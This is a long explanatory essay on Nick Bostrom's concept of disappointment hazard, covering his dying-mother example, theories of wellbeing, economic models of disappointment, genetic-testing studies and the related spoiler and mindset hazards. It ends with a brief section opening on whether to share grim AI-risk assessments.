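# Disappointment hazard: how true bad news can harm the person who learns it

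## Where disappointment hazard sits in Bostrom's typology

Disappointment hazard is the risk that true bad news will hurt the person who receives it, apart from any harm that the event itself does. Suppose a woman's house burns down while she is on holiday. She has lost the house whether or not she hears about it, but if a neighbour phones to tell her, the news will also make her miserable for the rest of her holiday.

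The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, whose paper *Information Hazards* (2011) names and defines some thirty ways in which knowledge can do harm. His 2009 draft already contains the same passage on disappointment that the journal *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* printed in 2011. The draft also has an epigraph from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow", which is missing from the published version. The epigraph suits disappointment hazard better than most of the other categories, since the paper deals mainly with enemies, markets, biases and dangerous inventions.

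### Only true information counts

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This covers both information that someone can use to do damage, such as a published bomb design, and information that makes the receiver suffer even if nobody acts on it, such as bad news.

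Bostrom excludes false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious, as when somebody believes that a carcinogenic medicine is safe. A forged telegram announcing a soldier's death therefore falls outside the category, although it would cause the same grief as a genuine one. The distinction still matters to the family, because telling them the truth can undo much of the harm of a forged telegram, while there is no such remedy for a genuine one.

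El Mawas (2025), in *Information Hazards as Activity and Content*, uses "information hazard" for anything that works through content to undermine the "epistemic aim of information", which is roughly the aim of accepting truth and avoiding falsehood. By that definition, the forged telegram is an information hazard and the genuine one ordinarily is not, which is the reverse of Bostrom's classification. The rest of this report uses Bostrom's definition.

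### Two ways of sorting hazards

Bostrom sorts hazards in two ways, first by how the information travels, which gives six "modes". A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and an idea hazard lies in a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent possibility that is already public. People can also pass on information by setting an example that others copy (template hazard) or by revealing something about themselves through what they say and do (signalling hazard).

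The remaining mode is evocation hazard, the risk that the way someone presents content triggers harmful mental states. Bostrom's example is a vivid description of an event, which can provoke reactions that a dry account of the same event would not.

His other sorting goes by effect, and it is the one that contains disappointment hazard. It has six broad groups:

- adversarial risks
- risks to social organisation and markets
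- risks of irrationality and error
- risks to valuable states and activities
- risks from information technology systems
- risks from development

Bostrom places disappointment hazard among the risks to valuable states and activities. Information in this group can do harm by changing how somebody feels, even if their behaviour stays the same, whereas in most of the other groups it does harm by changing what people or machines do. Within the group, Bostrom defines psychological reaction hazard as the possibility that information reduces wellbeing by causing "sadness, disappointment, or some other psychological effect in the receiver". Disappointment hazard is one of its three subtypes, along with spoiler hazard, which concerns fun that depends on suspense, and mindset hazard, which concerns a person's basic attitude.

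Bostrom sorts information hazards in two ways, and a single message can belong to a category in each. An officer who writes to tell parents that their son has died exposes them to disappointment hazard however he words the letter. If he also describes the wounds, he adds an evocation hazard, which he could have avoided by writing a plainer letter.

Bostrom defines disappointment hazard in one sentence: "Our emotional well-being can be adversely affected by the receipt of bad news." This covers more than disappointment in the everyday sense, which usually means that a hope has come to nothing. He introduces the category as bad news that makes people sad, and his main example involves despair. A patient who has expected a cancer diagnosis for months, and has no hope left, still falls under the definition when the doctor confirms it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021),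 a survey of the harm that AI text systems can do, includes a similar case in its section on information hazards: revealing a health diagnosis can cause the patient emotional distress.

### The dying mother

Bostrom illustrates the category with a mother on her deathbed whose only son is fighting in a faraway war. She faces the risk that he will die or be injured, which is not necessarily a risk from information, and the further risk that, if he does die, she will find out. Bostrom then supposes that the son has died and that a letter with the news is on its way. She will die in peace if the post is slow, but a prompt delivery would fill the little time she has left with "agony and despair".

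The details matter because in most real bereavements the two harms are hard to separate. A mother in good health who loses her son also loses his visits, and perhaps his help in old age and the grandchildren she was counting on. She would lose all of that even if she never learned of his death. Ten years later, it would be very hard to say how much of her unhappiness came from his death and how much came from learning of it.

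The deathbed setting removes nearly all of this. The mother has only days left, and with her son so far away, she probably would not have seen him again even if he had lived. He is dead in both versions of the story. The versions differ only in whether the letter arrives before she dies, so the difference between despair and peace must come from the news. Bostrom calls this harm disappointment hazard, and he describes the mother's exposure to it as severe.

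Her illness also makes it possible that she will never find out. A healthy mother would notice that her son had stopped writing. The army would try again, or his comrades would come home and call on her. Bostrom says that when a person is bound to hear eventually, the disappointment is in a sense "committed" when the bad event takes place, even though some time may pass before she feels it. In other cases, there is "a real chance" that someone who does not hear now never will.

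Whether a disappointment is committed depends on the receiver's situation as well as on the news. If two mothers lose sons in the same battle and both letters are delayed by three weeks, the healthy mother will still learn of her son's death, but the dying one may not live to. Commitment is also a matter of degree, since "bound to hear" and "a real chance" of not hearing are both judgements of probability. Bostrom does not say that committed disappointment is harmless. The healthy mother will grieve as much as anyone, and the delay only postpones her grief.

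### Why the hazard does not settle whether she should know

Bostrom writes that the mother's distress is enough to make the news a psychological reaction hazard, whether or not hearing it would be bad for her "all things considered". He does not conclude that she is better off if the letter comes too late. In the same way, a surgeon can call infection a hazard of an operation and still recommend the operation.

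He gives two practical reasons why she might need to know. She may want to alter her will, presumably because her son was to inherit, and concealing unpleasant news may erode trust more widely in society. The loss of trust would mostly harm other people. If families routinely hid deaths from the dying, a patient who heard that everyone at home was well would have less reason to believe it.

His other reason is philosophical and would apply even if she had no property and nobody ever discovered the concealment. On some theories, knowing important facts about the central concerns of one's life is part of having a good life. A mother who dies believing her son is alive has been living in what Bostrom calls a "fool's paradise", and on these theories her life may go quite badly despite her peace of mind.

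How much weight this carries depends on what wellbeing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out three standard families of theory, and they treat the letter differently:

- For a hedonist, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Practical matters aside, the late letter is simply better for her.
- On a desire theory, wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. Her wish for her son to live has failed whether or not she hears of it, but if she also wants to know the truth about him, the letter gives her something.
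- An objective list theorist names things that are good for people beyond pleasure and the satisfaction of desire. If knowledge is on the list, she gains something from the letter even while it makes her wretched.

The best-known argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users a lifetime of whatever experiences they like, all of them unreal. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, and many philosophers have taken this as proof that contact with reality matters for its own sake. That evidence has since weakened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports a 2014 study by Weijers in which 84% of participants preferred reality. But when De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already connected, the share who chose reality fell to 13%. This looks more like a preference for the status quo than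 a steady attachment to truth. Weijers also asked about a stranger who had already spent half of her life on the machine, and 55% chose pleasure over reality for her.

Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman is a closer match for the mother. He dies happy, falsely believing that his family and colleagues love and respect him. Many people feel that his life went worse than that of a man who had the same experiences but really was loved and respected. Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek reply that moral judgements distort this comparison, because the man who really was loved and respected also contributes something to the world.

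Even if Kagan is right about the businessman, the same verdict may not apply to the dying mother. She is wrong about one fact for a few days, and her son did love her, whereas the businessman was wrong about the people closest to him for much of his life. Bostrom also claims only that ignorance makes a life worse "other things equal", and here they are not equal, because learning the truth would deprive her of a peaceful death. The fool's paradise argument shows that her ignorance may be bad for her in some way, but it gives no reason to think that this outweighs the agony of knowing. Even if it did, it would not follow directly that somebody ought to tell her, because a theory of what is good for a person does not by itself determine what others may do about it.

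### When knowing is itself the harm

If knowledge can be part of a person's wellbeing, some knowledge might also be part of her *ill*-being. Bostrom calls this possibility belief-constituted value hazard. Information might lower wellbeing directly, whatever feelings it causes, because what a person knows or attends to is part of how well her life is going. His simplest case is someone with a basic preference not to know about a certain subject. On a desire theory, telling her about it frustrates that preference and so makes her worse off. He also suggests that people might value innocence for its own sake and lose it by learning things, and that everyone does better to know little about "our friends' bowels and our parents' bedrooms".

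Belief-constituted harm is clearly distinct from disappointment hazard in principle. Suppose the dying mother took a pill that blocked all grief, and then read the letter. The pill would remove the disappointment hazard, and any harm her new knowledge still did her would be belief-constituted. Unwelcome knowledge usually brings unwelcome feelings, so the two are hard for an observer to tell apart, and Bostrom concedes that the distinction can be difficult in practice. Disappointment hazard is easier to defend, since hardly anyone denies that distress is bad for the person who feels it, whereas the other category depends on a disputed theory of wellbeing.

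### What Bostrom left unmeasured, and how others use the term

Bostrom does not try to determine how common or serious any of these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He says one would have to address those questions before reaching a considered view about policy. The invented case of the dying mother makes it plausible that bad news can itself do harm, but it is not evidence of how often real people would have been better off not hearing bad news.

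Later writers have done little to fill that gap, because most of them apply the term to dangerous technology. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, notes this in a guide to the concept, which it considers most useful for large-scale and technological risks. The group also notes that hazards that harm only the person who learns the information have no established name, and suggests "knowledge hazards" or "direct information hazards", either of which would cover disappointment hazard.

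*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) discusses research on mousepox, H5N1 influenza and a botulinum toxin, and recommends disclosing findings in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can bring people with little biological training up to expert level or beyond, and describes that finding as a potential attention hazard. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee fill in a form before anyone withholds a result as an "infohazard", short for "information hazard". The first item on the form is a threat model, which states who could misuse the material, how, and at what scale. The committee could not name a misuser for a result whose only danger is that it would make its readers miserable.

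## How bad news lowers wellbeing, and when silence prevents it

Suppose a mother expects her son home from the war in the spring, then hears that he has died. She loses a future she was counting on, and how much her wellbeing drops depends partly on how sure she was that he would return. She grieves, and her grief usually eases as she gets used to living without him.

Economists who study disappointment use the word for the reaction to the fall. *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Bell, 1985) describes it as what people feel when they compare the result of a lottery with what they had expected. A $10,000 prize may make a winner much happier if it is the top prize than if it is the lowest. Regret, unlike disappointment, requires a choice. *Decision affect theory* (1997) describes it as the reaction to learning that another choice would have turned out better. The mother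 did not choose the war, so she can feel disappointment without regret.

Bad news can sadden people who made no choice and expected nothing better, and Bostrom's definition of disappointment hazard includes this sadness. The formal models describe only how far the news falls short of what a person expected, so they tend to understate the harm to a pessimist, such as a mother who gave up hope months before the letter with the bad news came.

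### What it costs to open the letter

Loomes and Sugden (1986) built a theory of choice on the same idea in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*. They start with the basic utility of an outcome, then add to it for elation if the outcome beats the person's expectation, or subtract from it for disappointment if the outcome falls short. The theory can explain why people choose between gambles in ways that break the standard axioms of expected utility, and Loomes and Sugden defended those choices as rational.

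In a lottery, the result and the news of it usually arrive together, but a soldier may die weeks before his mother hears. A model of disappointment hazard therefore has to treat the news, rather than the event, as the cause of the feeling. Kőszegi and Rabin (2009) do this in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*. Their main assumption is that people gain or lose utility when their beliefs about present or future outcomes change, and that bad news hurts more than equally good news pleases. They were writing about spending and saving, but the assumption also applies to the mother.

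Say that the mother values her son's survival at 100 and his death at 0, and gives him a 90% chance of survival. Her expectation is then worth 90. If she reads that he is dead, she loses 90, and if she reads that he is alive, she gains 10. Weighted by their probabilities, the two cancel out:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0

They would cancel whatever odds she gave him, as long as those odds were accurate. For the letter to hurt her on average, losses must weigh more than gains of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. If they weigh twice as much, news of his death costs her 180, and opening the letter costs her 9 on average:

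0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 180 = −9

More generally, if p is the chance that he is alive, V is the value of his survival and λ is the weight of losses relative to gains, the average effect is −(λ − 1) × p × (1 − p) × V. With losses counted double, it varies with her hopes as follows:

| Her estimate that he is alive | News of death | News of survival | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −180 | +10 | −9 |
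| 50% | −100 | +50 | −25 |
| 10% | −20 | +90 | −9 |

Bad news lowers a mother's wellbeing most when she was most hopeful, but opening the letter lowers it most on average when the odds are even. In the last row, a mother who gives her son a 10% chance loses only 20 when she hears the worst, but she has probably been miserable for weeks, which the model leaves out.

The average matters to someone who does not yet know the answer, such as a mother holding a sealed letter or a doctor deciding whether to offer a test. But an officer who has read the casualty list knows that his message will lower the mother's wellbeing by 180, with no chance of good news to offset it. Loss aversion makes the drop larger, but it would still be 90 without it.

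### When silence spares her

The officer can spare her this loss by saying nothing only if she would neither hear the news from someone else nor come to suspect it. Suppose she knows that if her son were alive, there would be an 80% chance of a letter from him by now. If none has come, she should lower her estimate of his survival from 90% to about 64%, and she will feel much of the loss though nobody has told her anything. Similarly, if someone always passes on good news and holds back bad news, people will eventually infer bad news from his silence.

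People who suspect bad news can suffer a good deal without hearing it. *Genetic Testing in Prion Disease* reports on relatives of people with an inherited, fatal brain disease. The researchers reached 19 of the 30 relatives who had sought advice about testing: six who had decided against the test, ten who had tested negative and three who carried the mutation. The six who decided against the test were still highly anxious, and about as anxious as those who had tested negative. Six people are too few to establish that the two groups were equally anxious, and the untested relatives may have been more anxious to begin with.

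Finally, she must have no use for the knowledge. If she would change her will, silence takes away that chance, and the calculation leaves out this loss. Whether knowledge is useful can also change over time. The ε4 variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and in the early 2000s, a healthy person who learned that they carried it could do nothing medical about it. Doctors now often test patients who are considering the newer anti-amyloid drugs, because carriers are more likely to suffer side effects, as Bradbury, Egleston and colleagues (2025) note in *CONNECT 4 APOE*. Their randomised trial compares giving people the result by telephone with giving it by video call, not with withholding it.

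### What delay changes

If the mother is bound to find out, delay cannot prevent the loss, but it gives her some more weeks of hope. Gollier and Muermann (2006), in *Optimal Choice and Beliefs with Ex Ante Savoring and Ex Post Disappointment*, model people who enjoy looking forward to a good outcome and suffer afterwards if it doesn't happen. On that view, the extra weeks of hope have value, but if she grows more confident in the meantime, she will also be more disappointed when she finds out.

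Kőszegi and Rabin give a reason to tell people bad news early. If news affects people less when the event is further away, they are better off hearing it sooner. A mother who learns in October that the army has cancelled her son's Christmas leave may mind less than one who learns on Christmas Eve. This reason applies less clearly to a death that has already happened, because no date is approaching.

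In their model, breaking news in pieces can also do extra harm, through false alarms and false hopes. Suppose the mother first hears that her son is missing, and her estimate drops from 90% to 50%. With losses counted double, her wellbeing falls by 80. If he turns out to be dead, it falls by another 100, for the same total of 180 as before. But if he turns out to be alive, she gains only 50 and ends up 30 worse off, whereas a single letter would have left her 10 better off.

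Kőszegi and Rabin work out when an early hint is worth having if good and bad outcomes are equally likely. The hint helps only if γ < 2(q − ½), where q is the probability that the hint is right and γ is the weight of early news relative to news on the day. For example, a hint that is right 75% of the time helps only if early news carries less than half the weight of news on the day.

Kőszegi and Rabin knew of no experiment in which researchers had asked people directly whether they dislike piecemeal news, but they cite indirect support from betting experiments. Gneezy and Potters (1997) let people bet on a lottery and found that they bet much less if they saw the result of every round than if they saw only the total for every three rounds. Bellemare and colleagues later found that the frequency of feedback explained most of the difference. But small bets are very different from bereavement.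 Kőszegi and Rabin also assume that people adjust fully to each piece of news by the next period, whereas people who break bad news gently usually do so because they think the listener needs longer.

### What happened to people who asked for the news

The best evidence here on how people cope with bad news comes from genetic testing. *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer’s Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) reports a randomised trial, known as REVEAL, of 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's. The researchers told 111 of them whether they carried the APOE variant ε4 and gave the other 51 only a general estimate of their risk. Everyone had first attended a 90-minute session with a genetic counsellor, who explained that the test had no medical benefit.

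Over the next year, the two groups were almost identical in anxiety (4.5 for those who were told and 4.4 for those who were not, on a scale from 0 to 63) and depression (8.8 and 8.7, on a scale from 0 to 60). Green and colleagues also measured distress about the test itself on a scale from 0 to 75, where 20 or more may indicate significant distress:

| | 6 weeks | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
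| Not told | 6.7 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Told they carry ε4 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Told they do not carry ε4 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

At six weeks, carriers scored 2.7 points higher than people who had not been told their results, but by six months the difference had disappeared. The six-week difference was not statistically significant, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference of 5 points, which the researchers considered clinically meaningful. Carriers were more likely than non-carriers to describe the effect of learning their result as negative, but no less likely to say they would take the test again.

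The news did not raise average distress, although loss aversion implies that it should. The group that learned their results averaged 6.9 on the distress scale over the year, compared with 7.5 for the other group, because the non-carriers' relief was at least as large as the carriers' distress. This is only weak evidence against loss aversion, since a questionnaire given six weeks later can miss a sharp reaction on the day, and the scale measures distress but not joy.

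Later interviews with REVEAL participants fit the idea that expectations matter. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers*, a systematic review of 14 studies, reports that 4 of 17 carriers felt relieved because they had expected a higher risk. Six carriers became more worried, and they described their results with words such as "frightening" and "disappointing".

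For Huntington's disease, the test gives a much firmer answer, since people with the full mutation will almost certainly develop the disease if they live long enough. *Do Attachment Style and Emotion Regulation Strategies Indicate Distress in Predictive Testing?* follows 33 carriers and 65 non-carriers of Huntington's or one of two other inherited brain diseases. On a scale from 0 to 4, the carriers' median distress was 0.32 before the test, 0.24 at the first follow-up and 0.35 at the second. The non-carriers' median fell from 0.28 to 0.21 and then 0.19. The difference between the groups was significant only at the second follow-up. Most of it came from non-carriers feeling better, since the carriers ended up about where they had started. But because the difference appeared late, people who seem fine soon after bad news may not stay that way.

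### Do people expect bad news to hurt for longer than it does?

Some people recover within months. The same review of Alzheimer's studies includes one by Romero and colleagues (2005), who asked people how they felt after learning their APOE result. Of 27 carriers, eight felt depressed after one month, five after four months and four after ten months. Most did not report feeling depressed at any of these points, but for a few, the feeling lasted most of a year or came back.

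None of these studies reports a comparison between how people expected to feel before the news and how they felt after it, so we can't tell from them whether people overestimate the harm. The closest evidence concerns medical opinion. When REVEAL began, the consensus was against APOE testing for healthy people, largely because of worries about its emotional effects. Those worries look exaggerated for the kind of people who joined the trial.

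But the people who joined were unusual. Of 301 people who took part in a first telephone interview, 118 dropped out before giving blood. Green and colleagues also screened out people with high anxiety or depression scores, and found that participants who had approached the study themselves were less anxious and depressed over the following year than those recruited through family registries. Randomisation made the two groups comparable with each other, but not with people who would never have volunteered. All the participants wanted the answer, and 16% of the group that did not get it withdrew, compared with 5% of the group that did. They had also chosen to take part and received counselling, unlike a mother who opens a letter from the army.

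*Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, a later review, raises similar concerns about the research on APOE, since most participants were well-educated women and follow-up lasted only about a year. It also reports that in some studies, people who learned their result came to think worse of their own memory and did worse on memory tests, a harm that mood questionnaires would miss.

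### People who would rather not know

Outside the clinic, most people say they would turn down bad news about the future. For *Cassandra's Regret*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017) commissioned face-to-face interviews with 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, chosen to match the national populations. Among the Germans, 89.5% did not want to know when their partner would die, and 4% did. Similarly, 87.7% did not want to know the date of their own death. When asked to imagine being newly married, 86.5% did not want to know whether the marriage would end in divorce. The Spanish results were similar.

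To explain this, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero suggest that people compare the most they could gain by knowing with the most they could lose, without weighing either by its probability, and avoid whichever choice they might regret more. By this rule, the mother who gives her son a 90% chance would leave the letter sealed even without loss aversion, because she could lose 90 and gain only 10. She would open it if she gave him a 10% chance. In line with the theory, people who avoided risk in a simple money gamble were also more likely to prefer ignorance, though only by about four percentage points on average.

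The survey questions were hypothetical, and people facing a real test seem to refuse much less often. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite earlier studies in which about 10% of Canadians with a family history of Huntington's declined a predictive test, and about 20% of Malawian adults at risk of HIV chose not to learn their results, even when offered money. Some of the gap must come from what people can do with the answer. Someone with HIV can seek treatment and protect a partner, but nobody can do much about a fixed date of death.

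Even so, some well-informed people refuse to learn their results. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, agreed to have his genome sequenced and published on condition that nobody told him his APOE result. He may have overestimated how much it would upset him, but we can't tell from REVEAL, because it followed only people who had asked to know.

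## How spoilers and changes of outlook differ from disappointment

Bostrom's other two psychological reaction hazards are mindset hazard, which concerns a person's basic attitude, and spoiler hazard, the risk that telling people something too early destroys fun that depends on ignorance and suspense.

### The football result

Bostrom's father sometimes had to work during an important football match. He would plan to watch the repeat and avoid any news that might give away the result until then. But Bostrom's grandfather, who had watched the match live, could never resist dropping hints, and the father would guess who had won.

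Bostrom's table of hazards lists spoiler hazard and disappointment hazard as separate types of psychological reaction hazard. However, he also calls spoilers "a special kind of disappointment", which suggests that spoiler hazard is a type of disappointment hazard.

If the father's team won, the result is good news that he would have been delighted to learn at the final whistle, but learning it beforehand still ruins the match for him. He may well feel disappointed in the everyday sense, because he was looking forward to an exciting evening, and perhaps that is all Bostrom meant. But disappointment hazard requires bad news, so the table is right to separate it from spoilers.

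If the team lost, the grandfather's hint both spoils the repeat for the father and disappoints him. Keeping quiet until the repeat is over would save the father's evening, but he would still be disappointed by the loss. Silence can also protect him much more easily than it can protect the dying mother. She must never hear of her son's death, whereas he only has to be kept from the result for a few hours, until he has seen the repeat.

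Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, who studied people who choose not to know, also treat avoiding bad news and keeping suspense as separate motives. According to Big Think, more than three quarters of the people they surveyed would not want to know the result of a football match they couldn't watch live, and 60% would not want to know what they were getting for Christmas. Most of those who didn't want to know about their presents were presumably keeping the suspense rather than avoiding bad news.

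### Suspense as uncertainty about later beliefs

*Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) gives a mathematical account of the two experiences that a spoiler destroys. A moment is suspenseful if a person's beliefs may be about to change a lot, as when a player steps up to take a free kick. Surprise comes afterwards and depends on how much the person's beliefs have just changed.

In the simplest version of the model, the suspense of each period is the standard deviation of what the person will believe at the end of it. Suppose the father gives his team an even chance of winning and knows that by half-time his estimate will have moved to either 75% or 25%. Counting only the probability of a win, the suspense of the first half is 0.25. In the second half, his estimate will move to either 100% or 0%, so the suspense is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.43. The total for the match is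 about 0.68.

If he learns the result before kick-off, his estimate jumps once, from 50% to either 0% or 100%. That gives him at most 0.5 of suspense, none of it during the match. He gets even that much only if he knows he is about to find out. If his father drops a hint over dinner, it surprises him and he feels no suspense beforehand.

His initial uncertainty limits how much his beliefs can move in total, but he gets more suspense if that movement is spread over many moments. If it were spread evenly over 90 minutes, his total suspense would be about 4.7. That figure depends on how finely one divides the match, but Ely and colleagues show that, for any division, people get the least suspense and surprise when they learn everything at once.

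The model also explains why good news can spoil a match. It squares each change in belief, so a rise from 50% to 100% counts as much as a fall to 0%. Ely and colleagues treat the wish for one's team to win as a separate source of utility, added to the utility from suspense. Disappointment, by contrast, depends on whether beliefs move up or down. The two accounts also differ on timing, because receiving news in pieces does extra harm in Kőszegi and Rabin's model, whereas a football fan wants it in as many pieces as possible.

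Some evidence suggests that the model describes real people. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports an experiment in which the definition helped to explain how much suspense players felt in a card game based on blackjack. *Unscripted drama* (Forrest, Tena and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 50,000 minutes of television audience figures for English Premier League matches and found that suspense and surprise partly determined how many people watched.

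But uncertainty is not always fun. Ely and colleagues note that people may be in no mood for entertainment when the stakes are very high, for instance while they wait for the outcome of an operation. A mother holding a sealed letter from the army is in suspense by their definition, but she is not enjoying it, so telling her what the letter says would not spoil any fun.

Some writers also doubt that suspense needs uncertainty. *Confronting a Paradox* collects several of their arguments, including the philosopher Walton's example of a child who feels suspense every time he hears a story he knows by heart. If they are right, a spoiler may damage a story less than the model implies.

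### Do spoilers reduce enjoyment?

The first experiment on this question found that spoilers made stories slightly more enjoyable. For *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories*, Leavitt and Christenfeld (2011) recruited 819 people through a university psychology department in San Diego and gave them short stories by writers such as Agatha Christie, Roald Dahl and Anton Chekhov. Each person read one story as the author wrote it and another after a separate paragraph that gave away the ending. In a third story, a paragraph of this kind was the opening. They rated each story from 1 to 10:

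| Type of story | Without spoiler | After a separate spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic twist | 5.79 | 6.20 |
| Mystery | 6.60 | 7.29 |
| Literary | 5.03 | 5.50 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small, between 0.18 and 0.34 standard deviations. Leavitt and Christenfeld suggest that knowing the ending makes a story easier to follow. It may also add tension, as when an audience watches Oedipus walk towards a fate he can't see.

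When the spoiler was the opening paragraph, it made no difference to the ratings. Leavitt and Christenfeld suggest this is because readers don't expect a story to give away its own ending completely. Ely and colleagues suspect instead that the people who read a separate spoiler were responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. That is possible, but most people believe that spoilers ruin stories, so anyone trying to please the experimenters might have been more likely to rate the spoiled story lower.

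*Spoilers and the Narrative Experience* (Rosenbaum, 2025) reviews the research that followed. In an experiment, Rosenbaum and Benjamin Johnson replaced the single rating with twelve questions and got the opposite result. Readers found unspoiled stories more fun, suspenseful, moving and thought-provoking. Daniel and Katz found that spoilers affected people's enjoyment of television episodes but not of short stories.

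In *The Role of Different Spoiler Types in the Experience of Short Stories*, Levine and Raines (2025) gave 326 students three stories with surprise or twist endings. They revealed the plot of one story beforehand, suggested what another was about, and left the third unspoiled. Neither kind of spoiler significantly affected enjoyment, and it made no difference how long before the story the students read the spoiler.

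Rosenbaum concludes that any effect of spoilers is small and depends heavily on circumstances. Her review discusses the studies individually, without a meta-analysis, so it gives no overall figure for the effect.

People are also bad at predicting what a spoiler will do to them. In one of the experiments Rosenbaum describes, Yan and Tsang told some viewers how a short film ended. These viewers expected to enjoy it less, but knowing the ending made very little difference. Other viewers learned about events along the way but not the ending. They expected no harm, yet enjoyed the film less. The results suggest that people can be in suspense about how something will happen even when they already know what will happen.

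Some viewers want spoilers. Brookes and colleagues showed people an episode of the series *Electric Dreams* and offered them a spoiler before the end. Viewers who worried about how the episode might make them feel were more likely to accept.

These results suggest that spoiler hazard is minor for fiction, but they are weaker evidence about football. The participants were mostly students, and many of them read short stories that the researchers had picked. A reader who knows the ending can still enjoy a good story's characters and prose, but a viewer who knows the score may get little from the repeat of a dull match. The Premier League figures suggest that suspense matters to football viewers, though they do not show how much a spoiler would reduce their enjoyment.

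### Too much history

Bostrom defines mindset hazard as the risk that "our basic attitude or mindset might change in undesirable ways" when we are exposed to certain kinds of information. His main example comes from Nietzsche, who warned that too much history can sap people's zest for life and stifle originality in art and culture. Nietzsche wrote, in a passage Bostrom quotes, of a degree of history "through which life atrophies and degenerates". Bostrom also suggests that knowing too much about the dark side of human motives might make people cynical, and mentions a common worry that scientific reductionism takes the mystery out of life.

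Nietzsche was concerned with the study of history rather than any particular fact. A history student who reads about one massacre may be upset for an evening, but if she reads about massacres and betrayals for years, she may stop expecting much of anybody. Hiding any one chapter from her would have made no difference, whereas somebody could simply hold back the letter to the dying mother. Protecting the student would require changing what she studies, or how. Nietzsche's warning, as Bostrom reports it, is also about how people approach and value history, so another student might read the same books and come to no harm.

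The student's cynicism is a general attitude toward people, whereas grief is a reaction to one event. She may be cheerful, but she now expects the worst even of new colleagues she has read nothing about. Her attitude can also outlast the beliefs that produced it. In ten years she may have forgotten nearly every massacre she read about and still distrust people. The mother's grief depends much more on what she believes. If she learned that her son was alive, it would give way to joy.

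But the student may not be worse off. Everything she read was true, so her new attitude may be more realistic than her old one. Someone who appeals to mindset hazard has to show that the attitude has changed for the worse, which is harder than showing that grief is painful. Nietzsche's loss of zest is a fairly clear change for the worse, but cynicism is less clear, because a person who trusts nobody will miss out on some friendships but also avoid some frauds.

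Suppose a man reads some neuroscience and philosophy, concludes that nobody has free will, and stops making an effort because he thinks nothing is up to him. Bostrom's categories cover only true information, so if the man's conclusion is false, it is an ordinary error and not an information hazard. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is true. One persuasive argument might also have changed his mind without years of reading, and Bostrom's definition mentions the kind of information but not the amount.

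The evidence for mindset hazard is thin. Bostrom introduces cynicism with "perhaps" and makes his point about history conditional on Nietzsche being right. Psychologists have tested whether people cheat more after reading arguments against free will, with mixed results. What people do a few minutes after reading a passage also reveals little about their lasting attitudes. To show that grim reading makes people cynical, researchers would have to follow readers for years and rule out that cynical people choose grimmer books.

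### Knowing the day of one's death

In his discussion of spoilers, Bostrom remarks that knowing "the day and the hour of their death" long in advance might cast a shadow over some people's lives. Such knowledge resembles a spoiler in that people may live more happily without it, but it differs in that hardly anyone enjoys the suspense of not knowing when they will die.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero class a person's death as a negative event. They use it to illustrate their theory, with the average life expectancy of American men, which was 76, as the reference point. A man who learns that he will die young can plan the time he has left, but he must also face an early death. If he expected to live to 76 and learns that he will die at 50, the news is plainly bad, and the harm is disappointment.

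Now suppose he learns that he will die at 95. The news is good, because he has gained 19 years. If it still makes him unhappy, perhaps because he starts counting down the days, the harm looks more like a change of outlook caused by a single fact. It is neither disappointment nor the loss of any fun.

Bostrom's phrase "long in advance" suggests that bad news does more harm the earlier people learn it. If people mainly feared living with the knowledge for a long time, the young should be the most reluctant to know when they will die. But the Max Planck Society's *No spoilers! Most people don’t want to know their future* reports that older adults in the survey were less likely than younger ones to want to know this. That fits a fear of imminent bad news better than a fear of living with it for decades, though the generations may differ for other reasons.

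A date of death can thus cause disappointment, a change of outlook, or both. The three hazards compare as follows:

| | Disappointment hazard | Spoiler hazard | Mindset hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is lost** | Hope or peace of mind | Suspense, and the fun that depends on it | A good basic attitude, such as trust or zest for life |
| **What kind of information does it** | Bad news | Early news of an outcome, good or bad | Usually a large body of information, sometimes a single fact or argument |
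| **Whether delay helps** | It postpones the harm, and prevents it only if the person never finds out | Yes, completely, if it lasts until the match or story is over | Unclear, since there is often no single message to delay |
| **How long the harm lasts** | Often months, sometimes much longer | About as long as the match or story | Possibly years, even after the person has forgotten the facts |

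## Whether to share grim assessments of AI risk

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake, and said researchers who could see the dangers carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

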